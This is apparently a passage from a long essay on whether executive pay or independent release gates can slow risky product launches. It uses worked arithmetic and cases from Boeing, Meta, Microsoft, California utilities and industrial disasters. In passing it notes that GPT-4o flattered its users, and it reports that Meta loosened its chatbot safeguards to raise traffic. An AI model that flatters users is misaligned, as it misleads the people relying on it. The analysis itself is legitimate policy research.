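She would release the model, even though she would lose all her shares in a disaster. If the disaster did $10 trillion of harm, waiting would save the public $10 billion on average and cost shareholders $7.5 billion, some of which rivals would gain. A longer holding period wouldn't change her choice, because the example already assumes that she still has all her shares when the disaster happens.

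AI developers decide whether to launch or delay a product far more often than drug companies or carmakers do. If each release carried a 0.1% risk of disaster, which might look negligible, a company that released ten models a year would have about a 5% chance of a disaster within five years. If each successful release also raised the share price, an executive who held shares would face the next decision with more money at stake and a run of good results to reassure her.

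## Two remedies: safety conditions in pay, and launch decisions held by others

A board that thinks its pay plan is rushing launches can change the plan or give the launch decision to somebody else. Supporters of safety-linked pay favor changing the plan because pay can influence all of the hundreds of choices an executive makes about staff, budgets and schedules long before a product's final review. Supporters of independent release gates doubt that a board can measure safety well enough to base pay on it, so they would give the decision to a person or body that earns nothing from the launch.

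### What a board can write into the contract

A board can choose among five devices, and it can combine them.

| Device | What it measures | When it applies | How an executive could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety weight | A safety score, which decides a fixed share of pay | Usually once a year | Argue for easy measures, or discourage staff from reporting incidents |
| Pay gate | Whether the company has met a safety condition | Before it pays any of the award | Keep a failure from being classed as serious |
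| Clawback | Misconduct, a restatement of accounts or serious harm | After it has paid the award | Dispute the findings, or settle without admitting fault |
| Deferral | Nothing in itself, but it gives faults time to appear | Between earning the award and receiving it | Hold back bad news until the payment date |
| Deadline extension | The length of a documented safety delay | When the company postpones a launch | Present an ordinary delay as a safety delay |

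Making pay conditional on no serious failure works only if the company defers payment. If it pays the award on the day it reaches the milestone, the newest products have had no time to fail. The company could instead claw back the award later, but recovering money is harder than withholding it. Since 2023, US stock exchange rules have required listed companies to recover excess bonuses after a restatement of accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong. The rules don't cover accidents, so a company that wants to recover pay after one has to write its own policy and enforce it against people it may still employ.

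The pay gate also gives executives the largest incentive to hide a problem. An executive who would lose $1 billion after a serious failure has a strong reason to argue that the failure wasn't serious.

### The same launch under different contracts

We can use the earlier launch-or-wait example to estimate the effect of each remedy. If the executive's $1 billion award has no safety condition, waiting six months for more tests costs her $70 million ($40 million from later payment and $30 million from the risk of missing the deadline) and saves her $12 million.

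Suppose the board gives safety a weight of 20%. It now pays $800 million for volume and up to $200 million, in cash on a fixed date, for a safety score out of 100. Six months of testing would raise the score by 10 points.

- Cost to her of waiting: 7% × $800 million = $56 million
- Benefit to her of waiting: 1.2% × $800 million + 10% × $200 million = about $30 million

She still gains $26 million by launching now. Her decision would change only if the board raised the safety weight to about 37% or the testing added more than 23 points to the score.

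The table gives the results for the other devices. Under the table's clawback, the company tries to recover whatever is left of the award after a failure but succeeds in only half of cases.

| Terms of the award | Waiting costs her | Waiting brings her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety condition | $70 million | $12 million | Launch |
| Safety weight of 20% | $56 million | $30 million | Launch |
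| Clawback | $70 million | $21 million | Launch |
| Pay gate that forfeits everything after a failure | $70 million | $30 million | Launch |
| Pay gate and deadline extension | $40 million | $30 million | Launch |
| Pay gate, deadline extension and full interest for the delay | Nothing | $30 million | Wait |
| Deadline extension and full interest, with no penalty | Nothing | $12 million | Wait |

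The executive still won't wait when she could lose her entire award for causing harm, but she will wait if lateness isn't punished, even with no penalty for harm. A board that wants more testing may therefore do better to stop punishing lateness than to punish harm more heavily.

With the pay gate and the extension in place, any interest payment above $10 million, or just over 2% a year, would make her wait, so the interest doesn't have to cover the whole delay. In the original example, everyone together gained $70 million from waiting, so this would be cheap. It might be hard to defend at an annual meeting, though, because shareholders would be paying an executive extra for launching late.

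Deferral can achieve the same thing without an extra payment if the payout date is fixed. If the award pays out in 2035 whether she reaches the milestone in 2029 or 2030, a six-month delay costs her no interest. A five-year wait that starts when she reaches the milestone doesn't have this effect, because each month of delay postpones the payout by a month.

Other inputs could also change her choice. With the pay gate alone, she would wait if testing cut the chance of failure by more than seven percentage points instead of three. With the gate and the extension, she would wait if testing cut it by four points, if the test took less than four and a half months, or if she discounted later money at less than 6% a year instead of 8%. But if she expected half of all failures to stay hidden until she had been paid, the gate would bring her only $15 million.

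The law can also impose a penalty. *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) proposes making the heads of AI companies personally liable if they knowingly endanger the public. This could influence a founder who doesn't need another award. But the executive in the example would wait under her original contract only if the prospect of prosecution after a failure seemed as bad to her as losing a further $1.9 billion. Prison might well seem that bad, but only if she thought a conviction was likely, and an executive who sincerely believed the product was safe would not have knowingly endangered anyone.

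Removing the pay penalty for a late launch also has a drawback, because an executive who loses nothing by waiting may wait too long. If the product saves lives, people will die because of the delay. She could also blame safety for a delay that poor planning caused. The board would need to limit the total extension and have somebody other than the executive confirm the reason for it.

### Whether a board can measure safety

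The example assumes the safety score is set honestly and the board gives it a large weight. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, give reasons to doubt both. They checked chief executives' 2020 pay at 97 of the largest US companies for measures of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, a broad category that includes safety. Slightly more than half the companies used such measures. Only about a quarter of those disclosed the weight, which was usually between 1.5% and 3% of the chief executive's pay and never more than 12.5%.

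At 3%, the executive in the example would lose $68 million by waiting and gain less than $15 million, so the measure would hardly affect her decision.

The safety goals that Bebchuk and Tallarita list mostly concern injuries to employees, and a factory with no accidents can still build a dangerous car. The goals for customers were mainly about satisfaction and service. Only Facebook and Union Pacific, a railway, included safety in their customer goals.

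Bebchuk and Tallarita also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about unmeasured tasks to these goals. A longer list of goals doesn't solve the problem, because the board can add only what it can measure. Executives can also meet a goal without achieving its purpose. A company can reach an emissions target by selling its dirtiest plants to a private buyer and continuing to buy their output. Similarly, a robotaxi company could lower its crash rate by moving its cars to quiet suburbs, without improving the software.

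They consider weak boards an even more serious problem. Chief executives have considerable influence over the directors who set their pay, and a vague goal makes it easy to award an unearned bonus. Outsiders can check whether a bonus was earned only if the company publishes a clear goal, the result, and enough context to show whether the goal was difficult. Nine companies published both a goal and a result for at least some of their measures. Only Exelon, an electricity company, met all three conditions, for its measures of how often power cuts happened and how long they lasted.

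That exception supports the case for safety-linked pay. Many of the goals in the study were as vague as "inclusion" or "sustainability", but crashes per million miles can be counted, much like power cuts. A robotaxi company could publish its target, its result and the figure for human drivers. An AI developer would find this much harder, because there is no agreed way to measure how close a model came to causing a disaster.

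*In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans*, from the Center On Executive Compensation, summarises a rebuttal by the pay consultant Ira Kay, who argues that boards consider these interests because doing so is essential to a company's survival and success. Some evidence also suggests that such pay can work. A 2023 study by Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein, cited in the Stanford review *Feet to the Fire*, found that companies that tied pay to climate goals later reduced their emissions, with no effect on operating performance or the share price. Those companies may have planned the cuts before they changed the pay, and emissions are easier to measure than a safety margin.

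Pierre Chaigneau, a finance scholar who studies executive pay, thinks these measures are generally unnecessary, according to CoBS Insights' *Where ESG Doesn't Pay Off* (2023). The article adds that the measures have to work within complicated pay packages with conflicting incentives. The example has this problem, since the safety score competes with an $800 million reward for volume. Boards usually put such goals in the annual bonus. Bebchuk and Tallarita suggest that accounting rules are one reason, because long-term share awards get favourable treatment only if their targets are objective. A safety goal in the bonus affects the smaller part of the executive's pay.

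### The proposal at Meta

In May 2026, Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal to study whether the company could tie senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models and chatbots. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) argued for the proposal on behalf of investors with more than $800 million of Meta stock. Two juries had found against Meta in child-safety cases that March, one imposing a $375 million penalty, and more than 2,400 other lawsuits were pending.

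Meta's board replied that its pay programme already supported the company's priorities, that its pay committee was best placed to design the programme, and that a report was unnecessary. Proxy Impact answered that the programme contained no specific, measurable child-safety condition with an assigned weight. It also noted that 36 institutional investors managing $3.6 trillion had complained in October 2024 about the lack of performance conditions in Meta's executive pay.

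In one example, Proxy Impact cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta loosened the safeguards on its chatbots to increase traffic, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, overruled staff who objected. Safety-linked pay is meant to change decisions like that one. But Zuckerberg receives a salary of $1, no bonus and no share awards tied to performance, so he has no performance pay that could be linked to safety.

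A child-safety condition in pay could affect the executives below Meta's chief executive. The investors' press release, carried by PR Newswire (2026), describes a new plan worth hundreds of millions of dollars to each of them, which pays in full only if Meta's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031. The investors believe Meta has the data to measure child safety, such as harassment reports and the number of underage accounts it removes.

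As with car recalls, a low number in these counts can mean either less harm or less detection. Proxy Impact itself notes that Meta's reports of child sexual abuse material fell by 6.9 million in the year after the company began encrypting messages, which made the material harder to find. A bonus for reducing reports would have rewarded that fall.

The proposal received 169 million votes, with 4,777 million against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That is 3.4% support, but Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, and *Meta AGM Results* calculates that support was 11.1% among everyone else. It also calculates that 87.3% of those other votes supported an annual vote on executive pay, and the investors say that earlier child-safety proposals had won up to 59% of independent votes. Meta's outside shareholders seem to care about executive pay and child safety, but few of them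 wanted a study of linking the two. The proposal asked only for a report and did not address launch dates, so even if it had passed, it would not have created a contract that could delay a release.

### Who can stop a launch

Supporters of independent release gates can point to medicines, which companies can't sell without FDA approval. Few other products face such a strict requirement.

| Product | Who can stop it before launch | What the government can do afterwards |
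|---|---|---|
| Medicines in the US | The FDA | Withdraw approval |
| Cars in the US | The carmaker, and some states for driverless services | Order a recall |
| Advanced AI models in the EU | The developer | Demand changes, restrict sales or have the model withdrawn |
| Advanced AI models in the US | The developer, though the government can apply pressure | Use other laws, such as export controls |

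US carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards, which include no general test of how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate once a car is on sale. California, however, requires a permit for driverless services. The state suspended Cruise's permit, which stopped a service that Cruise's executives had declined to pause.

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model can release it without approval, but must notify the European Commission if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test such models and to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This resembles car regulation more than drug approval, because the Commission's main powers apply to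 models already on the market. A recall is of little use once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

The US system is voluntary on paper. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out using this process as a licensing requirement. After the government's review, a model would go to selected "trusted partners" rather than to everyone at once (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026).

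Developers may have less choice than the order implies. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organisations. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default. Its executives' pay didn't determine that launch decision.

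The rules behind this pressure are hard to check. The administration completed its framework in August but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

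Even if every developer takes part, 30 days is much shorter than the six months the engineers in the example wanted. A test of hacking ability also would not have detected that GPT-4o flattered its users.

The president could require developers to pass a review before launch only if an existing law allows it or Congress passes a new one, according to Just Security. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed such a law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for evaluation, the law firm King & Spalding reports. The bill would regulate the product rather than the pay of the people who launch it.

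### Choosing a gatekeeper

Companies can also give a safety officer the power to delay a launch, which requires no new law. But an officer who owns shares faces a smaller version of the chief executive's problem. If she holds $5 million of stock and the price falls by 5.25%, the average drop that Hendricks and Singhal found after a launch delay, her decision costs her about $260,000. Adam Scholl's 2024 essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes that companies stop giving shares to the people who judge AI risks. This would be difficult for some start-ups, which often pay in shares because they are short of cash, but it should not be for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

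Paying the officer in cash removes only one source of pressure, since the chief executive may still control the officer's budget, promotion and job. An officer who reports to a board committee has more protection. Some investors have asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, in the proposal *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, listed by the investor network PRI. SHARE reports that Alphabet removed civil and human rights from that committee's duties in October 2025, and that Meta and Microsoft already assign AI to a board committee. But a committee that oversees AI may still lack the power to stop a launch. Meta faced complaints about its chatbots despite having such a committee, and directors on these committees usually own shares too.

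An outside tester is more independent of the company. Ball (2025) proposes private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, that would certify developers who choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Certification would add an outside check, but the legal protection would reduce what developers pay for harm, which would give share-owning executives less reason to prevent it. The effect on public safety would depend on how strict the certifiers were, and a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one.

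*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that governments should require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers, with their own money at risk, would insist on minimum safety measures before providing cover. It argues for outside enforcement on the grounds that managers at these companies would put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. But this works only if insurers will have to pay when a catastrophe happens. Proxy Impact reports that a Delaware court released Meta's insurers from defending the company in child-safety cases because the claims arose from deliberate design choices. An AI catastrophe could lead to the same dispute.

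### How the two sides answer each other

Supporters of safety-linked pay reply that whoever holds the launch decision sees only what the company shows them. The executive chooses the engineers, funds the tests and decides how to present the results, so outside approval works better if she also wants the tests to be thorough. Approval at launch also comes too late if an AI model causes harm inside the company before release. And a pay contract can weaken the approval requirement by protecting the executive's pay when a launch is blocked or restricted. Elon Musk's award may do this, because it lets him earn some tranches without the usual operational milestones after a regulator restricts a Tesla product.

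Opponents of outside control over launches can also argue that governments misuse the power to block them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the treatment of Anthropic as an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that it had more to do with a quarrel over military use of the company's models than with the models' dangers. Even so, Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. RANE warns that such restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

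Supporters of independent gates answer that a board too weak to tell its chief executive to wait is unlikely to write a contract that makes the executive want to wait. The arithmetic also supports their position, because the contract changed the executive's decision only after the board had extended her deadline and paid her for lost time. Those changes remove most of the reward for speed, and a board willing to make them could choose not to pay for volume.

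They can also argue that a clause in one executive's contract has no effect on her company's rivals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development in September 2026, putting safety ahead of growth even at a cost. Any of them could have slowed down alone, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that their proposals depend on the companies acting together and on some government regulation. Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had already asked the US government in July to help build the means to slow development if necessary. A deadline extension keeps one executive from losing pay over a late launch, while a gate that applies to every developer also reduces what the companies lose by launching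 late.

The two remedies can be combined. A board could count a vehicle or subscription towards a volume milestone only after an independent tester has confirmed that the product met its testing threshold. Launching early would then earn the executive nothing, even if a failure was unlikely, and the board wouldn't have to invent a safety score. But if the contract still had a deadline and paid no interest, six more months of testing would cost her $70 million, giving her a reason to pressure the tester.

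## Whether safety-linked pay has worked

Boards have tied executive pay to safety for more than twenty years. Boeing is an especially useful case because it changed the weight of safety in its bonuses twice in two years while building largely the same aircraft. This allows a comparison of one company under different pay plans, although much else at Boeing changed at the same time.

### Boeing's bonuses after the door-plug accident

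On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. At the time, Boeing's three businesses (airliners, defence and services) based 75% of their annual bonus score on financial results and 25% on operational goals. The new plan, quoted in The Advisors' Blog's *How Boeing’s Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (2024), raised the operational weight to 60% for Commercial Airplanes, the airliner business, and left it at 25% for the other two. It also limited the operational goals in all three to safety and quality.

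Executives who worked for the whole company received the average of the three scores, so safety and quality made up about 37% of their score. That is also the weight at which the executive in the launch-or-wait example would agree to more tests, but in the example it applied to her whole award. Boeing applied it only to the annual bonus, a small part of its executives' pay.

Most of the goals for Commercial Airplanes measured how well the factory worked. They included reducing rework (repairs to faulty work) and "traveled work" (jobs that move down the production line with the aircraft because they weren't finished at the right station). Another goal was to deliver the 737 MAX aircraft that Boeing had built before 2023 and still had in storage. This goal was partly about quality, because repairs to the stored aircraft took mechanics away from the main line. But it also added a delivery count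 to the part of the bonus that was supposed to balance the pressure to deliver.

The board attached a safety condition to long-term share awards too. Executives had until the end of 2024 to survey employees on how well they had absorbed the company's system for managing safety risks. By then they also had to set limits for several aircraft programmes, including the 737, that would determine when a plane needed a safety assessment before it moved further down the line. They would lose 25% of the shares they had earned under the award's cash-flow goals if they finished in 2025, and all of those shares if they finished later.

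This put a large part of their pay at risk, which is rare. But management could complete both tasks regardless of what the survey found or how many faults the limits caught.

Boeing also cut the value of its 2024 share grants by about 22%, the amount its share price had fallen since the accident. The chief executive, David Calhoun, received $13.25 million in shares instead of $17 million. The cut stopped executives from gaining extra shares because of the lower price, but left them with as many as they would have received without the accident. For example, if a share cost $100 before the accident and $78 afterwards, $17 million would have bought 170,000 shares before it and about 218,000 after it. The reduced grant would have bought about 170,000 at the lower price.

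### Two very different years

Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) reports that in the bonus results for 2024, Commercial Airplanes and the defence business both scored 0% and services scored 56%. Calhoun, who left in August, received no bonus for the year. The average bonus for the executives whose pay Boeing publishes was 14% of target, excluding the new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, who wasn't in the plan.

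The new safety weight probably made no difference to the Commercial Airplanes score. If the board simply added the two parts together, a total of zero means that the business scored zero on finances and zero on safety and quality, so the old weights would have given the same result. A strike had also halted production of the 737, 767 and 777 that autumn, so the year's financial results would have been poor regardless of quality.

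For 2025, a year after the accident, the board replaced the three scores with a single company-wide score. Financial results counted for 80% and a scorecard for "safety and execution" for 20%. Boeing presented this as a way to unite its staff, and the score now determines bonuses for more than 100,000 employees. For executives running the airliner business, the change cut the weight of safety and quality from 60% to part of that 20%.

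| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of safety and quality at Commercial Airplanes | 60% | Part of a 20% scorecard |
| Weight in defence and services | 25% | Part of the same 20% |
| Bonus score | 0%, 0% and 56% | 131% for the whole company |
| Airliners delivered | 348 | 600 |

The delivery figures come from Boeing (2025) and Boeing (2026), and the 2025 total was the highest since 2018.

Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) breaks down the 131%. Each part could contribute up to twice its weight. The last column applies the points to Ortberg's $3 million target bonus.

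| Part of the 2025 score | Weight | Points earned | Worth to Ortberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40% | 76 | $2.28 million |
| Core earnings per share | 20% | 0 | Nothing |
| Revenue | 20% | 40 | $1.20 million |
| Safety and execution | 20% | 15 | $0.45 million |
| Total | 100% | 131 | $3.93 million |

Revenue earned the maximum score, and free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and investing in it) came close. Both rise when Boeing delivers more aircraft. Safety and execution fell short of the 20 points Boeing awards for being on plan. The shortfall cost Ortberg $150,000, less than 1% of the $22 million in target pay, including shares, that Boeing's *Proxy Statement* lists for him that year.

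At target, the whole scorecard, of which safety was only a part, was worth $600,000 to him, or 2.7% of his pay. That is close to the top of the range Bebchuk and Tallarita found typical of such measures in 2020.

The board can also adjust each executive's bonus using an individual score that takes into account how they handled safety and quality. The score can reduce the bonus to zero or raise it by up to a fifth. For 2025, every executive on the published list received a score of 100%, which left their bonuses unchanged.

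Boeing would answer that its financial measures also reward safety. Its proxy statement lists "first-time quality and safety" among the drivers of cash flow, earnings and revenue. This is partly true, since an aircraft built properly the first time costs less and leaves the factory sooner. Defenders of long-dated equity make the same argument, and it has the same gap here, because a fault that nobody notices before delivery doesn't reduce that year's revenue.

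### When a safety delay lowers the safety score

The "execution" half of Boeing's scorecard matters most for launch decisions because it covers progress on aircraft still in development. For 2025, Boeing listed certification delays to new versions of the 737 among the disappointing results. It listed as an achievement that engineers had settled on final design changes to fix a problem with the engine anti-ice system.

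These two items conflict. If engineers find a fault in an unfinished aircraft and ask for time to redesign a part, certification slips, and the delay counts against executives on the scorecard meant to reward them for safety. The board set no fixed weights within the scorecard and scored it as a whole, so it could forgive such a delay. An executive deciding in March can't be sure what the board will forgive the following February, but a deadline extension would settle that in advance.

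The delays ended in 2026, when US regulators certified the 737-7 in the third quarter and the larger 737-10 in October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026). Boeing's executives had lost very little money over the missed dates, so their bonuses are very unlikely to have decided when the company met the regulator's requirements.

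### Why Boeing's factories improved

By Boeing's own figures, quality got much better. Rework on the 737 and 787 fell by 30% in 2025. Traveled work on 737s leaving the factory had fallen by 75% since March 2024, and by an average of 60% across all Boeing airliners. The recorded employee injury rate was 1.54, against a target of 1.6.

If the bonus had driven this improvement, the improvement should have slowed in 2025, when safety lost most of its weight in the bonus at Commercial Airplanes. Boeing doesn't publish the figures year by year, so it's impossible to tell whether it slowed, but nothing in the results suggests that it reversed.

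A better explanation is that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had capped production of the 737 after the accident. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six indicators of the factory's health:

- how proficient employees are at their jobs
- hours spent repairing defects that got past an earlier check
- shortages of parts from suppliers
- hours of rework on each aircraft
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory
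- defects that the factory missed and that come to light before delivery, around the time an aircraft gets its airworthiness certificate

Boeing had to keep six indicators within set limits before it could build faster, and the FAA agreed to a higher production cap in late 2025. The company used the same indicators in its bonus scorecard. For executives whose bonuses depended mostly on revenue and cash flow, permission to build more aircraft was worth far more than a few points for safety. The condition on production therefore tied the financial part of their pay to quality as well.

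This arrangement has outlasted the cap. Boeing (2026) began moving from 42 towards 47 aircraft a month in the second quarter of 2026, and Ortberg has said that a shortage of wings held the increase back. He wants to reach 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Part of the increase is to come from a new production line. Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the FAA must complete an audit before that line can deliver any aircraft.

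The quality figures may be unreliable because Boeing compiles them, and because rework hours would also fall if mechanics reported fewer faults. A Boeing survey provides some evidence about the risk of underreporting. In 2025, the company surveyed more than 900 employees about interference with their work, as part of a programme for staff who carry out certification tasks on the FAA's behalf. The survey found a statistically significant improvement since 2022, but only 62% replied, and people who fear their managers may be less likely to answer.

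Less reassuringly, the presidents of Boeing's business units decide which safety risks go to the chief executive's regular reviews, according to the company's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026). Those presidents earn bonuses on revenue and cash flow. However, the chief safety office reports directly to a board committee at every regular meeting, so bad news can also reach the board that way.

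### Cash flow as reward and punishment

Boeing's executives lost a great deal of money after the accident, mostly through awards that were not tied to safety scores. In 2023 some of them had received performance shares that depended on free cash flow over three years. The goal was $15.5 billion, but Boeing used up $11.8 billion, so the shares paid nothing. The company attributes the shortfall to slower production after the accident, the 2024 strike and losses on fixed-price development contracts. The board made no adjustment to spare the executives, unlike the drug distributor that left out opioid costs when calculating bonuses.

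Defenders of long-dated equity can fairly claim this as a success. A safety failure reduced cash flow, and executives who had been in their jobs since 2023 lost pay as a result. They still collected 51% of the target value of their 2023 awards, because part of those awards was restricted shares that had risen in price.

The critics can cite the same award. Higher deliveries bring in cash, so throughout 2023 the award gave executives a reason to deliver aircraft faster. It penalized them for the accident only afterwards. There is no evidence that the award contributed to the accident.

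For 2025, Boeing replaced performance shares with options, with an exercise price 20% above the market price, because it found long-term targets too hard to set. In 2026 it brought performance shares back as 30% of long-term awards. Half of them depend on free cash flow from 2026 to 2028, and half on how Boeing's shares perform against those of other large companies. Under Boeing's *Non-U.S. Notice of Terms* (2026), the cash-flow award pays 25% to 200% of the target number of shares, or nothing if cash flow is below a minimum. Free cash flow is the award's only performance measure, so safety can affect the award only through the clawback.

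The cost of past safety failures may reduce this award too. In the first nine months of 2026 Boeing had negative free cash flow of $359 million, after paying about $700 million in settlements to the US Justice Department, presumably over the 737 MAX crashes. Without those payments, free cash flow would have been positive. If the board counts them when it calculates the award, executives who joined long after the crashes will lose some pay because of them. That is hard on Ortberg, but it shows his successors that their pay will also depend on safety failures from before their time.

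Boeing's clawback is broader than Tesla's. Boeing can recover pay from an executive who compromised safety by breaking a law, regulation or company policy, or who negligently supervised someone else who did. Harm to the public is enough to trigger it, without a restatement of accounts. But it may not cover a launch with a thin safety margin, and the board can choose whether to announce any recovery, so outsiders can infer little from the lack of an announcement.

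Another weakness of clawbacks is that they deter executives much less if a new employer will reimburse them. Boeing's 2025 pay included $7 million in cash for its new finance chief, Jesus Malave, to make up for shares his previous employer had clawed back. Nothing suggests that clawback concerned safety.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft linked pay to security, a different kind of product safety. In 2023, hackers connected to China broke into its email service and read the messages of senior US officials. A US government review board found in 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security.

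Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2024 that security would determine one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus for the financial year starting that July. If that part makes up 30% of a bonus, security accounts for 10%, or $1 million of a $10 million bonus.

A larger pay reduction came before the formula took effect. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 to reflect his responsibility for security. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, according to Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement. His total pay still rose sharply, to about $79 million, because most of it came in shares.

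Halving Nadella's bonus sent staff a clear signal, and the cut was several times what the new formula could have taken away. But Nadella asked for the cut himself, after a public scandal. A chief executive who expects to decide whether to accept a penalty is under little pressure when he approves a release. Unlike Boeing's factory indicators, the security measure also can't distinguish an undetected attack from no attack. A company can count the old accounts it has closed and the passwords it has replaced, but those counts don't show how many ways attackers could still get in.

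### California's condition on utilities

California wrote safety-linked pay into law in 2019, after power lines had started some of the state's worst wildfires. One of them, the 2018 Camp Fire, killed 85 people and led the utility PG&E to plead guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The law, AB 1054, created a fund to help utilities pay for later fires and offered them a safety certificate.

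When a utility with the certificate asks to recover the cost of a fire, regulators presume that it acted reasonably unless somebody raises serious doubt. The certificate also limits how much the utility must pay back to the fund. To get it, a utility needs an approved fire-prevention plan, a board safety committee and an executive pay structure that promotes safety through measurable, enforceable goals. A state office has to approve the pay structure every year.

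In California, this gives shareholders a reason to want a strict safety condition on executive pay, because they stand to lose billions of dollars if the board refuses one. At most companies, a board that adopts such a condition takes on extra trouble and gets little in return.

The law is much less strict about what the pay structure must contain. It allows a utility to tie all incentive pay to safety, and to deny all of it after causing a catastrophic fire that kills someone, but requires neither. Denying all of it would be the strictest kind of pay gate.

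Under the softer version, executives' bonuses can rise even when safety worsens, as happened at Southern California Edison. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2025 that the utility's equipment had started 178 fires in 2024, up from 90 the year before. The company cut executive bonuses because of its safety results, but only by a few per cent. Results on other goals more than offset the cut, and four of the five best-paid executives at its parent company received cash bonuses up to 17% larger than in 2023.

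The Eaton Fire, which broke out near Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Edison held a valid safety certificate that day, and has acknowledged that its equipment, including a disused power line, may have started the fire.

The fire began a week after the 2024 bonus year ended, so it didn't count toward that year's results. Annual scores always have this problem with rare disasters, because neglect may build up over ten years while the loss falls on whoever is in charge when the disaster happens. Deferring the bonus for several years would help, because the board could still cancel it.

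PG&E's record since the law is more encouraging. It changed the settings on its lines so that the power shuts off within a fraction of a second when something touches them, and in 2022 it reported about two thirds fewer fires on those lines than in earlier years. The new settings also caused more power cuts for customers. But PG&E had gone through bankruptcy and a criminal conviction, and a regulator was checking its fire-prevention plans. Any of these could explain the change without the bonuses. The law also did not prevent the Dixie Fire of 2021, which started when a tree fell against a PG&E line and burned nearly a million acres.

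### Low injury rates before three disasters

Most safety measures in executive pay count injuries to employees. Three disasters show how badly that count can mislead a board.

BP's Texas City refinery exploded in March 2005 when workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's bonus plan based half of the bonus on costs and a tenth on safety. The safety part depended on the rate of recorded injuries, which in 2004 was the lowest in the site's history. That low rate helped convince managers that the refinery was safe, while old equipment and skipped maintenance made an explosion more likely.

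An injury rate mainly reflects falls, cuts and strains, because these are common. Suppose a refinery has 20 such injuries a year and a one-in-200 annual chance of an explosion. Managers cut maintenance, and the chance of an explosion doubles to one in 100. In 99 years out of 100 there is still no explosion, and the injury rate stays the same. If the managers spend some of the savings on gloves and handrails, the injury rate falls.

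Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. In its proxy statement the following spring, the company called 2010 the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", based on the frequency and potential severity of incidents. A quarter of the executives' bonus depended on safety, and they received about two thirds of the maximum for that part. After a public outcry, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

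The board's formula worked as written. One explosion adds only a few incidents to a rate based on thousands of workers, and the rest of the fleet had a good year. The board could have overruled the result, as it had before. After four workers died in 2009, Transocean withheld its executives' bonuses for the year to underline its commitment to safety. The Deepwater Horizon exploded a few months later. One case can't prove that forfeiture doesn't work, but executives who had just lost a year's bonus over safety did not, or could not, prevent the disaster.

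Massey Energy paid its chief executive, Don Blankenship, partly for how much coal it produced and partly for keeping down the rate of injuries that made miners miss work. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal mine safety agency concluded in 2011 that Massey had let explosive coal dust build up and had put production ahead of safety. Supervisors recorded hazards in the company's production records but left them out of the official safety book that inspectors read. They also warned miners underground when inspectors arrived.

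Of the three, Massey is the closest to a volume award with a safety score attached. Tonnage was easy to verify, but the safety record depended on what Massey's own people chose to write down. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a board reason to worry about that combination. A jury convicted Blankenship in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he served a year in prison, a harsher penalty than any bonus plan could have imposed.

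### Studies of many companies

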